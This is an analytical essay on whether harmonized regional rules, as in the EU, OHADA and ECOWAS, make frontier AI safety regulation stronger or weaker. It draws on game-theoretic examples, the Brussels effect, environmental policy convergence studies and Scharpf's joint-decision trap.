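# Whether harmonized regional rules make frontier AI safety regulation stronger or weaker

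## Regional harmonization and frontier AI safety rules

Regional harmonization is when several neighbouring states align their rules on a subject, through a common text or common goals. Governments have long used it for company law, trade and working hours, and some now use it for artificial intelligence. People disagree about whether it strengthens or weakens the safety regulation of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that develop them. Common rules leave those companies fewer lenient places to choose from, but they also bind every state to whatever the group could agree on.

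Suppose a company is deciding where to base the team that will train and release its next model, and two neighbouring states, A and B, both want to host it. State A requires an outside laboratory to stress-test the model before release, while State B requires only that the company publish a safety policy. Tshilidzi Marwala draws a similar contrast in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) and warns that the choice with the least risk for the developer may carry the most risk for everyone else. If the company picks B, people in A can still use the untested model over the internet. If the two governments instead agree on a single rule, adopting A's would leave the company no lenient neighbour to move to, but adopting B's would remove a protection A already had. A compromise is harder to judge because it would make B's rule stricter and A's looser.

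Companies engage in regulatory arbitrage when they choose where to locate, register, sell or come under supervision in order to face weaker rules. Relocation is the most visible form, but Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies that operate from a permissive jurisdiction and reach customers in a restrictive one through intermediaries. Governments can also take part. In the model in *AI regulation*, a journal article on competition and regulatory capture, companies share some gains from arbitrage with a local jurisdiction, which gives its officials a reason to keep the rules light.

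### What the rules ask for, and why one state's rules affect another

Most safety rules for frontier models require developers to look for dangers before release and report incidents afterwards. In a risk assessment, the developer works out how a model could cause serious harm and compares the level of risk with some standard of what is acceptable. Part of the evidence comes from evaluations, which test, for instance, whether a model can help with a cyberattack or give a novice useful assistance with a biological weapon. Security rules require developers to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Incident reporting rules require developers to document and report cases in which their AI caused harm or could have.

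Few places have turned these duties into law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, describes the early examples. The EU AI Act sets requirements for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice helps companies meet them. For the most advanced models, the code covers risk assessment, evaluations, information security and serious incident reporting. California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires transparency about incidents and about a company's safety framework, which is its own plan for managing severe risks. South Korea's AI law uses a different test for who must comply, placing duties on "high-impact" systems in critical sectors. Elsewhere developers mostly regulate themselves, and twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

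A state's choice among these approaches affects its neighbours because companies train a model in one country and sell access to it in many others. The model may then harm people who live far from its developer. Applications in healthcare, finance and education also rely on a small number of models, so one flaw can affect all of them at once.

Those models come from very few countries. According to figures reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024, and developers in China 24.2%. The example of A and B is therefore simpler than the situation most regions face. For a group of West African states, or for much of Europe, the developer is already abroad and unlikely to move in. A regional rule can bind that developer only as a market-access rule, which applies to anyone who sells into the territory, wherever they are based.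 Developers then practise arbitrage mainly by staying out of the market, offering less in it, or serving it indirectly, rather than by moving offices.

### Five legal forms

Regional organizations can put safety duties into several kinds of text, which differ in how much they leave to each state.

Non-binding guidance leaves nearly everything to national governments. Under Article 288 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2012), recommendations and opinions have no binding force. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has issued a non-binding guide on the governance and ethics of generative AI. Its members hope the guide will bring their policies closer together, but each remains free to ignore it.

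A directive is an EU law that requires member states to achieve a result and leaves them to write it into national law, a step called transposition. EUR-Lex's *European Union directives* gives the usual deadline as about two years. The working time directive, for example, requires rest periods and a limit on weekly hours, and each national parliament writes the law that implements them. If a state fails to transpose a directive, the European Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, and the state may be fined. Until transposition, a directive has little effect on private companies. A citizen can sometimes rely on a clear and unconditional provision against the state, but not against another private party. This limit matters for AI safety because the rules are nearly always meant to change what companies do.

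A supplementary act is a binding legal instrument adopted by the heads of state of ECOWAS, the Economic Community of West African States. ECOWAS used to work mainly through protocols and conventions, which could wait years for national parliaments to ratify them, and it introduced the newer acts to avoid that delay. According to ECOWAS's *45th Ordinary session of the Authority of Heads of State and Government*, supplementary acts bind both the member states and the community's institutions. It is less clear how far they apply to companies. ECOWAS describes its regulations, which are a separate kind of act, as directly applicable in member states, but does not describe supplementary acts that way. Yet in the preamble to ECOWAS's *Supplementary Act A/SP.13/02/12 on Sanctions Against Member States* (2012), the heads of state recalled that decisions of the community's supranational bodies apply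 directly and in full. On a cautious reading, a supplementary act commits a government immediately but may not affect companies until that government acts domestically.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without transposition. A developer in Lisbon and a developer in Warsaw face the same text on the same day. However, EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* notes that certain member states have opt-outs from some regulations.

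The uniform act leaves states the least discretion. Uniform acts are the business laws of OHADA, the Organization for the Harmonization in Africa of Business Law, and they apply directly in all member states. Under OHADA's *Treaty on the Harmonization in Africa of Business Law* (2016), a council of justice and finance ministers adopts each act, which normally takes effect ninety days after publication. The treaty gives national parliaments no vote, and they cannot override an act later, because it prevails over conflicting national laws passed before or after it. EU regulations also prevail over national law, through the case law of the Court of Justice, so the two forms differ little. A uniform act may provide for criminal sanctions, but each state keeps the important power to set the punishment.

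### Floors, ceilings and mutual recognition

Whether a government may be stricter than its neighbours depends on whether the common rule is a floor or also a ceiling, which its legal form does not reveal. Under minimum harmonization, the rule sets a floor and each state may be stricter. According to EUR-Lex, the EU often chooses this approach because some members already have higher standards and would otherwise have to lower them. Under maximum harmonization, states may neither weaken nor exceed the common rule.

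In the example of A and B, the common rule might require developers to test models with their own staff. If this is a minimum rule, it raises B's standard and lets A keep requiring tests by an outside laboratory. A maximum rule would also raise B's standard, but A would have to repeal its stronger requirement. Developers would benefit because they could run one set of tests for both markets. Much of the disagreement about harmonization is over whether that convenience is worth what A gives up. People who praise "common rules" and people who attack them may also have different versions in mind.

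Under mutual recognition, each state keeps its own rules but accepts the others' approvals, so a model that has passed in B can enter A without passing A's tests. On its own, this makes safety in A depend on the quality of B's inspections. Marwala, who favours mutual recognition, avoids this problem by tying it to core safety standards. Governments would first agree on shared definitions of unacceptable risk, then honour certificates issued under an accepted technical framework. He would also make developers keep auditable records of how they trained and tested a model, as a condition of selling it. His proposal borrows a good deal from harmonization, since the certificates are worth accepting only if the standards behind them are similar.

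### The EU, OHADA and ECOWAS

The European Union has 27 member states and began as a project of economic integration centred on a single market. It legislates mainly through directives and regulations. Of the three organizations here, only the EU has a binding law on frontier AI shared by its members.

OHADA dates from a treaty signed in Port Louis, Mauritius, in October 1993, and has grown from 14 members to 17, according to JD Supra's *Reforms to OHADA Commercial Law*. Its members, mostly in West and Central Africa, wanted simple, modern business law that would encourage investment. OHADA works mainly through uniform acts, which the ministers must adopt unanimously.

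ECOWAS is a West African economic community whose members must remove barriers to trade and to the free movement of people. It shrank from 15 members to 12 in January 2025, when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left (DW, *ECOWAS loses membership of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger*, 2025). Its highest form of legislation is the supplementary act, which ranks above the regulations and directives that its ministers pass.

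OHADA and ECOWAS are relevant to AI regulation because people have begun to treat them as precedents. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) suggested that uniform AI rules across African countries might save companies and regulators money, and cited OHADA as proof that agreement on that scale is possible. OHADA does prove that, but its record comes from business law, and the relevant ECOWAS record comes from trade and data law. Those records can show how a group of states adopts a common text, amends it and gets members to obey it. They are much weaker evidence of whether such a group could supervise a handful of foreign companies whose products change every few months.

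### Four tests of strength

Regulation can be "stronger" in several ways that do not necessarily change together, including coverage, strictness, enforcement and adaptability. Coverage is which developers and models a rule binds, and in how many states. Strictness is how much the rule requires of them. Enforcement is who checks compliance and what the penalties are for a breach. It needs separate attention because a promise alone is weak evidence of conduct. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies' fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments varied from one measure to another. Adaptability is how quickly the rule changes as the technology does.

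A rule can do better on one of these tests and worse on another. Suppose A and B adopt their common rule as a ceiling, apply it to every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power, and agree that neither may change it without the other's consent. Coverage improves because developers in B now have a duty to test. Strictness rises in B and falls in A. Enforcement may not change if each state still relies on its own small regulator.

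Harmonization has made the rule less adaptable, which in time also reduces its coverage. Several existing rules use training compute as their threshold. Developers have since learned to improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it answers, a technique known as inference-time scaling, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may undermine such thresholds. A model could stay below the threshold and still be as dangerous as those above it. Acting alone, State A could change the threshold as soon as its parliament passed an amendment. Under the common rule, it must first persuade State B, which may prefer the current threshold.

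### The trade-off in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues write that without strong international coordination, countries find it harder to deal with harms that cross borders and with firms that relocate to escape stricter rules. Countries also differ in their capacity to govern AI, and incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective. But they also write that coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces regulatory experimentation, and can require long negotiations between governments with different priorities. It can also deny states the flexibility they need to fit rules to their own institutions and economies. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether and where coordination is required, and in what form.

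That restraint is partly due to the document's mandate, which does not include making policy recommendations. The passage also does not estimate how much arbitrage takes place or how much experimentation a common rule would prevent, and it discusses international coordination in general rather than regional rules. A regional group should find agreement easier than the whole world would, because it has fewer members with more in common, but it also closes fewer gaps, because a developer can still go outside the region.

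The loss of experimentation should count for more with AI than with company accounts, where regulators have had generations to learn what works. Bengio and colleagues judge it too early to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, California and South Korea will affect companies' practices or the risks themselves. They also find that tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. A region that adopts one testing rule now is therefore relying on a method that nobody has yet shown to work, and if every member must use it, no member can provide the comparison that would reveal a bad choice. But letting members set different tests is informative only if developers submit to them. If developers can avoid one member's tests by moving to another member, or by serving the first member's customers from there, the experiment may end before anyone learns much from it.

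## The case that common rules make safety regulation stronger

The case for common rules starts from competition between governments. A frontier developer brings jobs, tax revenue and prestige, so several states want to host one. If developers prefer lighter requirements, each state has a reason to require a little less than its neighbours, which then have a reason to lower their own requirements. Political scientists call this a race to the bottom. Even a government that cares about safety can join the race, because it may want strict rules everywhere but refuse to be the only one that has them.

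Under a common rule, countries can't compete for AI developers by offering weaker safety requirements than other members. Supporters add that a company can skip one small country but will hesitate to give up a whole region's customers, so the group can demand more than any member could alone. Members can also share the cost of evaluation and regulatory bodies that none of them could staff alone.

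### A race between two states

Suppose one developer will locate in whichever of States A and B has laxer rules, bringing that state benefits worth 10. If the rules match, the developer divides its operations between the states and each gains 5. A model released under lax rules also causes expected harm of 4 in each state, wherever the developer is, because people in both states use it.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
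|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| **A is lax** | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 by staying strict and 6 by relaxing its rules, since relaxing brings it all of the developer's business but also harm of 4. If B is lax, A gets −4 by staying strict, because the developer has left but A still bears the harm, and 1 by relaxing too. A therefore does better with lax rules whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both end up lax with 1 each when they could have had 5 each, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

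A binding common rule prevents the outcomes in which one state is strict and the other is lax. The governments then choose between 5 each under strict rules and 1 each under lax ones, so both prefer to be strict. The rule has to bind because each state would still gain 1 by quietly relaxing after it had signed. If the agreement fines states that relax, a fine of more than 1 keeps A strict as long as A expects B to be strict. If A expects B to cheat, the fine must be more than 5, because staying strict alone leaves A at −4 instead of 1. An agreement with a fine between 1 and 5 can therefore work while its members trust each other but fail once they stop.

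The result also depends on how heavily governments weigh the harm. If they put the harm to each state from lax rules at 6 instead of 4, a state that undercut its neighbour would get only 4, less than the 5 it gets when both are strict, so it would have no reason to loosen its rules first. A race is most likely where officials think the danger is modest compared with what they stand to gain.

### When the rule follows the customer

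The game assumes that a developer faces the rules of the state where it is based, but many AI rules don't depend on where the developer is based. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the EU AI Act covers American and Chinese developers if they make their models available in the EU. Market-access rules like this one change the game's payoffs.

Suppose A requires tests for every model sold to its people. A developer that moves to B still faces those tests, so the rules no longer affect where it goes, and each state gains 5 from hosting its share. If an untested model harms only the people of the state that admits it, A gets 5 with strict rules and 1 with lax ones, whatever B does. The race therefore ends without B's agreement.

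But some harms cross borders even when sales do not. Someone in B might use an untested model to attack hospitals in A. A then gets 1 whenever B is lax, whether or not A is strict. Neither state gains by undercutting the other, but common rules are still worth having because neither can protect itself alone. They should also be easier to agree on than in the original game, because no state has to give up a chance to win the developer.

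A company's location still matters when a state cannot impose a duty as a condition of sale. A company might use a powerful model only in its own laboratory, where a foreign market-access rule would not apply. Location also matters when a state cannot enforce its rule, for instance because customers reach the model through an intermediary abroad.

The game also leaves out states beyond the region, where a developer can still go. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) treats full unanimity as unrealistic but predicts that basic alignment between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do a lot to deter arbitrage. On that view, common rules among states with no frontier developers can stop those states from undercutting each other, but do little about competition between the places where developers already work.

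### Markets too large to abandon

Competition between states can also make rules stricter. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described how other American states tightened their limits on car exhaust after California did, which he called the California effect. The legal scholar Anu Bradford explains in *Exporting Standards* (2014) that manufacturers must meet California's limits to sell cars there. Because one production line costs less than two, they have a reason to build all their cars to the strict standard. The effect requires a large market, a public that wants strict rules, and savings from making a single version.

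The California effect may not extend far beyond cars. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) studied the overall cost of pollution control in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played a minor role at best. The evidence is better for cars. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports a pattern consistent with the effect among developing countries that export vehicles and parts to stricter markets.

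Bradford's "Brussels effect" is the same mechanism on a global scale. Companies adjust to EU rules to sell in Europe, then apply those rules everywhere, even if no other government changes its law. Some of them then lobby their home governments for the same standard, so domestic rivals bear the same costs. Bradford sets five conditions for the effect, and frontier AI meets some of them better than others.

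The market must be too valuable to replace. The EU's is large and rich, but its value to a particular company depends on its share of that company's sales. Bradford cites an EU directive on scrapped vehicles, which influenced Korean and Japanese manufacturers but had little effect on American ones, because they sold almost no cars in Europe. An AI developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could also decide to wait.

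The regulator must have the expertise to write rules and the power to punish or exclude companies that break them, and it must want to be strict. The EU has the legal powers. Its rules for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026, and most leading Western developers, though not Meta, had signed the voluntary code that accompanies them (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). It is less certain that the EU will use those powers. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) argues that the code's success depends on political will and on institutions able to enforce it.

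Bradford's account also requires that whatever a rule targets cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe when product rules tighten, but capital can leave, so she expects races to the bottom over corporate tax more than over product safety. A rule about models sold to Europeans meets this condition, but a rule covering only models trained in Europe would not, because a company can train its next model elsewhere.

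Finally, it must be impractical for a company to keep different standards for different markets. Testing comes close to meeting this condition because once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU, it has the results for everyone else who uses the same model. Safeguards and release dates are much easier to vary by country. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes developers choosing between compliance paperwork for Europe alone and paperwork that regulators elsewhere could also accept.

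Some early evidence points to a Brussels effect for AI. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) covers a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide. Of the firms that cited the AI Act in their disclosures, 47% had headquarters outside the EU. The foundation called the effect visible but "not yet broad-based". Even that description may overstate the effect on frontier safety, since a company can cite a law without applying it to customers elsewhere, and the sample was not limited to companies that build frontier models.

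Regional harmonization matters here because it creates the large market. With 27 sets of national rules, a developer would make 27 decisions about whether to comply, most of them about small countries. Bradford said in an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit that the market must be both large and "sufficiently homogeneous". She also observes that the European Commission has often found it easier to raise the standards of lax members than to make strict members lower theirs, which partly answers the objection that groups settle on their least demanding member's rule.

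The argument is weaker for poorer regions. Bradford thinks emerging economies are unlikely to gain regulatory influence as fast as their markets grow, because they have less regulatory capacity and find it harder to put consumer protection ahead of their firms' profits. ECOWAS members could combine their markets under one AI rule, and a developer might still choose to stay out rather than comply.

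### Arbitrage or fragmentation

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that AI will see a Brussels effect or a global set of rules soon, but their analysis gives like-minded states a reason to harmonize. They first model regulation within one country as a game. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company that finds the rules too costly can leave the market. Depending on the costs at each step, the result is no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or companies withdrawing. The threat of withdrawal is somewhat credible, since Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe.

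When many countries regulate at once, *AI regulation* describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. Governments can let their rules differ and accept that companies will exploit the gaps, or each can enforce its own rules against everyone, in which case companies may have to build separate models for different countries or leave some markets. Either outcome is expensive for companies, because training a large model is most profitable when they can sell the same model widely.

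Harmonization reduces both problems, so companies may support it too. Lancieri and colleagues point to merger control, where competition authorities brought their rules closer together through the International Competition Network and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The authorities had a strong incentive to do so because a single country could block a large international merger.

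Lancieri and colleagues expect clubs rather than a worldwide agreement because governments treat AI as a matter of security, economic sovereignty and industrial policy. States that share interests have fewer disputes to settle in these areas, and can still gain some of the savings of a larger market. They think American allies and partners are the most likely members. Their argument supports harmonization among states that want similar things from AI, whether or not they are neighbours. A regional group whose members disagree about whether to attract developers or restrain them would be a poor club.

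They also warn that companies could bring about harmonization by persuading governments everywhere to regulate lightly. In the two-state game, that would be a binding agreement on the outcome worth 1 to each state, so the common rule would end the race at the result it was already heading for.

### Shared evaluators and regulators

The argument from pooled capacity holds even without a race. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a new model costs 6 and spares each state harm of 4. Neither A nor B would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost, each pays 3 and comes out ahead by 1. One evaluation is enough for both states because the model is the same in each. Staffing may be a bigger constraint than money, since a small state could have the budget for an evaluation team and still fail to find people who know how to test a frontier model.

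States could share evaluators without sharing rules, but sharing evaluators works much better under common rules. If one state wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack and another wants to know whether it discriminates between job applicants, they will need different tests.

The evidence for this argument is indirect. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) collects criticisms of poorer countries' adoption of EU-style digital law, including that these countries may lack the capacity to enforce it. A shared regulator would help with enforcement, but not with another criticism, that European rules can fit badly with other societies and economies.

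Better evidence comes from cases in which states share a law but not a supervisor. In a regulatory sandbox, companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will shop around among national sandboxes for the authority they like best, even though the same act governs every sandbox. Lancieri and colleagues claim that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement of the EU's data protection law.

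If they are right, identical rules did not end arbitrage, because companies could still benefit from which officials applied them. This favours a joint regulator over a common text alone. However, companies would then have only one regulator to win over, and if they succeeded, no stricter authority elsewhere in the region could make up for it.

### Forty environmental policies in 24 countries

AI laws are too few and too new to show whether harmonization raises or lowers standards, but environmental law has a longer record. *Environmental Policy Convergence* (Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer, 2008) examines what made countries' policies more alike between 1970 and 2000, including binding international rules, communication between governments, trade competition, and domestic factors such as income.

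Experts reported at ten-year intervals on 40 policies in 24 mostly European countries. The policies ranged from lead in petrol to forest protection. The researchers scored all 276 pairs of countries on whether both had a policy, used the same instrument and set similar limits. Average similarity rose from 4% in 1970 to 56% in 2000, while the share of countries that had adopted the average policy rose from 11% to 78%.

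Harmonization helped to explain the change. After accounting for the other factors, pairs of EU members converged by about three percentage points more per decade than other pairs, though this estimate was only weakly significant. Countries that joined the same international institutions also converged faster, and the evidence for this was stronger. Communication had a separate effect. Hungary, for instance, copied Germany's limits on heavy metals in industrial waste water, though no EU-wide rule required it. The amount of trade between two countries made no clear difference.

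Countries can become more similar by relaxing their rules as well as by tightening them, so convergence alone doesn't show that rules became stricter. Holzinger and colleagues report that policies did become much stricter, but their statistical models explain only the growing similarity. Two of them, Holzinger and Sommerer, tested the direction of change in a later German article, *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?* (2012), which followed 17 numerical standards in the same countries from 1970 to 2005. Governments changed these standards 918 times, and 865 of the changes made them stricter. Some of the other 53 were not real relaxations. For example, 16 reflected a new EU method of measuring nitrogen oxides from cars.

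Countries tightened their standards more often if they belonged to the EU or joined international environmental institutions. The estimate for the whole period is that EU members tightened their standards about 37% more often, again with weak statistical support. Greater openness to trade did not lead countries to tighten their standards more often.

These results support the claim that harmonization goes with stricter rules, but they offer much weaker support for the claim that states race to the bottom without it. If trade did not lower standards, there may have been no race for harmonization to stop. Holzinger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that governments expected competition and agreed on common rules before it could start. In an earlier article, Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) did find that countries sought harmonization when competition was imminent, but the convergence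 data fit either explanation.

There are other reasons for caution. Environmental policy barely existed in 1970, so countries had little to relax, and Holzinger and Sommerer counted every new standard as an upward change, however lenient. Most of the international rules were also minimum standards, so the findings offer little evidence about rules that cap how strict a country can be. Both studies measured laws, not how governments applied them. Holzinger and colleagues warn that countries may still race to the bottom in implementation, because a country can pass a strict law for its reputation and then neglect to apply it.

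### Whether AI models are like cars

One objection is that regulating cars and power stations is a poor guide to regulating AI. Inspectors can measure a car's exhaust and customs officers can stop the car at the border, but a developer can release a model over the internet and change it the next day.

The German article separates product standards, such as limits on car exhaust, from process standards, which govern how a factory operates. By its counts, about 97% of changes to product standards and about 91% of changes to process standards made them stricter. Many theorists expect races to the bottom mainly over process standards, since these raise a local factory's costs while foreign goods made under laxer rules can still come in. But EU membership was clearly linked to tightening only for product standards after 1990. The EU had harmonized all six product standards in the sample and only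 three of the eight process standards.

The more encouraging evidence applies to laws that require tests before anyone can sell a model, because they regulate the model as a product. Rules on how laboratories guard their model weights are more like process standards if they cover only laboratories on the state's own territory, and there is less evidence for harmonizing those.

The comparison with environmental regulation is weaker on relocation. Holzinger and colleagues left capital flight out of their measure of competition partly because earlier research had found that companies very rarely move abroad to escape environmental costs. A steelworks is hard to move, but it is not yet clear whether the same is true of AI developers.

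Measurement is a more serious difference. A carbon monoxide limit is a number, so anyone can tell which of two countries is stricter and whether a car complies. Laws on frontier AI require risk assessments and evaluations, and regulators have no agreed measure of their quality. Two states could adopt the same wording on testing, but one might accept a week of checks by the developer's own staff while the other expected months of work by outsiders. Developers could then choose the more lenient state.

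## The case that common rules make safety regulation weaker

Critics of harmonization make four arguments. A government that cares little about AI safety can hold out until the others weaken the rule enough for it to accept. Years later, it can use the same veto to stop them from tightening the rule. Once every state has the same rule, nobody can compare it with a different one. And if the rule contains a mistake, every state makes that mistake at once.

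Each of these arguments depends on a different assumption. States that hold out for weaker rules do damage only if the stricter states would have kept stricter rules on their own and cannot exceed the common one. A veto over amendments matters if safety rules need tightening and national parliaments would have tightened them sooner. Losing the chance to compare national rules is serious only if governments would have learned from each other's results. A mistake in a common rule is worse than separate mistakes in national rules only if the common rule pushes companies toward the same behaviour.

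### A bargain among five states

Suppose five states score testing rules by strictness, with higher numbers for more demanding tests. Acting alone, they would choose 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. They want a single market for AI services under one uniform rule, which no member may weaken or exceed, and all five must agree to it. The state that would choose 2 will accept anything up to 4, because its companies would gain access to customers in the other states. The other four would rather have the market with a rule at 4 than no market, so the five settle on 4, which is below the average of 5.6 they would have chosen alone.

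V's rule becomes stricter and W's stays the same, but X, Y and Z become laxer. Average strictness falls from 5.6 to 4. In a review of a book on EU decision-making, Leiren says governments with vetoes can agree only at the "lowest common denominator". That slightly overstates the problem here, since V moved from 2 to 4 in return for something it wanted more.

The comparison with 5.6 is fair only if the states would have kept those rules. If competition for developers had lowered all five to 2, a common rule at 4 would make them all stricter. Z's rule might also have little practical effect. A rule at 4 that a developer obeys in five states may protect people better than a rule at 9 in one small state that the developer skips.

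Holzinger and colleagues found that EU members tightened their rules, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that common standards fall to the level of the most reluctant member. But most of the rules behind that tightening were minimum standards, and a minimum would have left X, Y and Z free to keep their own rules.

### When a weak rule is worse than none

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which a weak common rule can leave people worse off in states that had no rule before. The model has a regulator and two companies, a creator that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, which then agree on how to share their revenue. The creator invests in safety first, and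 the specialist can add more. Revenue rises with the safety of the finished product, and each extra unit of safety costs a company more than the last.

In the worked case, the product earns 1 for each unit of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. If the companies split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875. The creator has a reason to contribute because the specialist would not make up the difference if the creator did less.

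Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the creator, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The creator can stop investing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 by itself or give up the business. The creator then earns 0.245 without spending anything. The specialist spends about 0.240 to earn 0.245, so it still makes a tiny profit and stays in business. The product ends up at 0.49, slightly less safe than with no rule. In Laufer and colleagues' version, the companies bargain over their shares after learning of the rule, and the safety level is still 0.49.

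A lower floor can reduce safety further. With equal revenue shares, a floor of 0.38 lets the creator earn 0.19 without investing, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it stops and safety drops to 0.38. At a floor of 0.37, the creator would earn less by stopping, so it keeps investing and the floor has no effect. For costs of this shape, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

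If regulation covers both companies, so that the creator must reach 0.5 and the specialist must bring the finished product to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not achieve this through a private promise, because without a rule to prevent it, the specialist would gain by doing less once the creator had invested.

In the model, a safety floor backfires only if it is below the level of safety that the companies would have reached anyway. If they would have done almost nothing, even a modest floor helps. The result also depends on customers paying more for safer products, since otherwise the creator would have little reason to invest in safety. The model has one regulator, whose penalties are strict enough that nobody cheats, so it does not show how a group of states would bargain.

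If its governments are reluctant to regulate, a region with no frontier developers may find it easiest to agree on light duties for local businesses that use AI and none for the foreign developers that create it. That arrangement backfires, but a common rule can avoid it by also placing duties on developers, as the EU AI Act does for general-purpose models.

### A veto over every later change

Suppose new AI models turn out to be more dangerous than the five states' governments expected, and every state now wants a rule 3 points stricter than it wanted before. Each will vote only for a change that brings the common rule closer to its own preference.

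| State | First preference | Common rule | Preference after the risk rises | Strictest change it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| W | 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| X | 6 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| Y | 7 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| Z | 9 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

V now wants 5. A rule at 6 is as far from 5 as the present rule at 4, so V will reject anything above 6. Because changes need unanimity, the rule can rise to 6 at most. X, the state in the middle, wants 9, and the five states would have averaged 8.6 acting alone. Although all five governments agree that the danger has grown, the common rule is now at least 2.6 below that average, compared with 1.6 when they signed.

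This is an example of lock-in, in which a rule stays in place even though its makers would no longer choose it, because changing it needs wide agreement. The best-known account of how this happens is *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), by the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. It compares the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, with West Germany, where the federal government ran some programmes jointly with the regional governments, or Länder. In both systems, the member governments took part directly in central decisions and, in practice, had to agree unanimously.

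Much of his explanation concerns what happens when talks fail. States that don't yet have a common policy can still act alone if talks fail, so each signs only if it expects to gain. Once they have a common policy, it stays in place when talks fail, and a single member that still prefers it can block a replacement, however much conditions have changed. The other members may also be unable to act alone because of pre-emption, in which the law of a larger unit displaces local law. If the group has pre-empted national law and cannot agree on something better, no government can deal with the problem.

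Scharpf illustrates this with the Community's farm policy. The German government had insisted on high guaranteed prices to protect its farmers' incomes. Farmers then produced huge surpluses, and the Community paid more and more to buy, store and dispose of them. Germany paid more into the Community's budget than it got back, but its officials had badly underestimated the cost. By the time they recognized this, they could change the policy only with every member state's consent. Britain also thought its contributions unfair. In 1984, it took the threats of British exit and of the farm policy's bankruptcy to win even makeshift adjustments.

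Governments also have a reason to keep the voting rule that causes the problem. Each would have to give up its own veto to remove the others', and Scharpf found that even governments that favoured closer integration hesitated to do so.

However, Scharpf and his colleagues first identified the trap inside Germany, so slow amendment is not limited to international groups. Scharpf (1997) observed that coalition governments, federalism and judicial review create many more "veto points" in other European countries than in Britain. A deadlocked regional council should therefore be compared with real national parliaments, which may also be slow to amend their AI laws as the technology changes. The critics still have a point, because five separate parliaments are unlikely to deadlock at the same time. If X's parliament is deadlocked, Y's can still amend its own law, whereas under the common rule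 both must wait for V.

A veto also prevents states from loosening a rule. If developers persuaded V to ask for a return to 2, any other member could refuse. A government that expects heavy lobbying against its AI law might therefore welcome lock-in. Delays to European AI rules suggest that such lobbying can succeed. The critics' argument is strongest if dangers grow faster than legislators foresaw, because states then have to tighten the rule and the most reluctant one decides by how much.

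### Majority votes, package deals and delegation

Groups of states do escape the trap, most simply by no longer requiring unanimity. If four votes out of five were enough, V alone could not block a rule at 9. W would vote for it because 9 is 2 away from W's preferred 7, while the present rule is 3 away.

Falkner (2011), in *The EU's Decision Traps*, notes that since Scharpf first wrote, the EU has replaced unanimity in most areas with qualified-majority voting, which requires only a large majority. Meanwhile, new members have made governments' interests more diverse. Scharpf himself had doubted that formal majority voting would change much, because governments share an interest in respecting one another's vetoes. Outvoting a state can also shift the problem to enforcement, since that state may do little to apply a rule it voted against.

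A package deal lets V keep its veto but gives it a reason not to use it. The other states could pay for V's testing laboratory, or support V on fisheries in return for its vote on AI. Scharpf found that governments won't accept less than they get from the current policy, which makes such deals expensive. For example, when West Germany needed to help declining industrial areas, the federal government had to find additional money for new programmes.

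Scharpf also thought compensation tends to fail when a proposal's costs are certain and its benefits are uncertain and spread across many people. AI safety rules fit that description, because a developer can add up what it spends on tests, but nobody can identify the attack that the tests prevented. He saw more hope in what he called problem-solving, in which governments pursue a shared goal instead of guarding their own shares. This is easier when governments feel vulnerable to the same threat, so a serious AI incident might do more to get a rule adopted than years of bargaining.

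The five states could also delegate, keeping the duty to test in their treaty and letting an expert agency decide which tests count. *Harmonizing Internationally to Harmonize Internally* treats accounting standards as a case of such delegation, in which global rule-making gave the EU a way out of its own deadlock.

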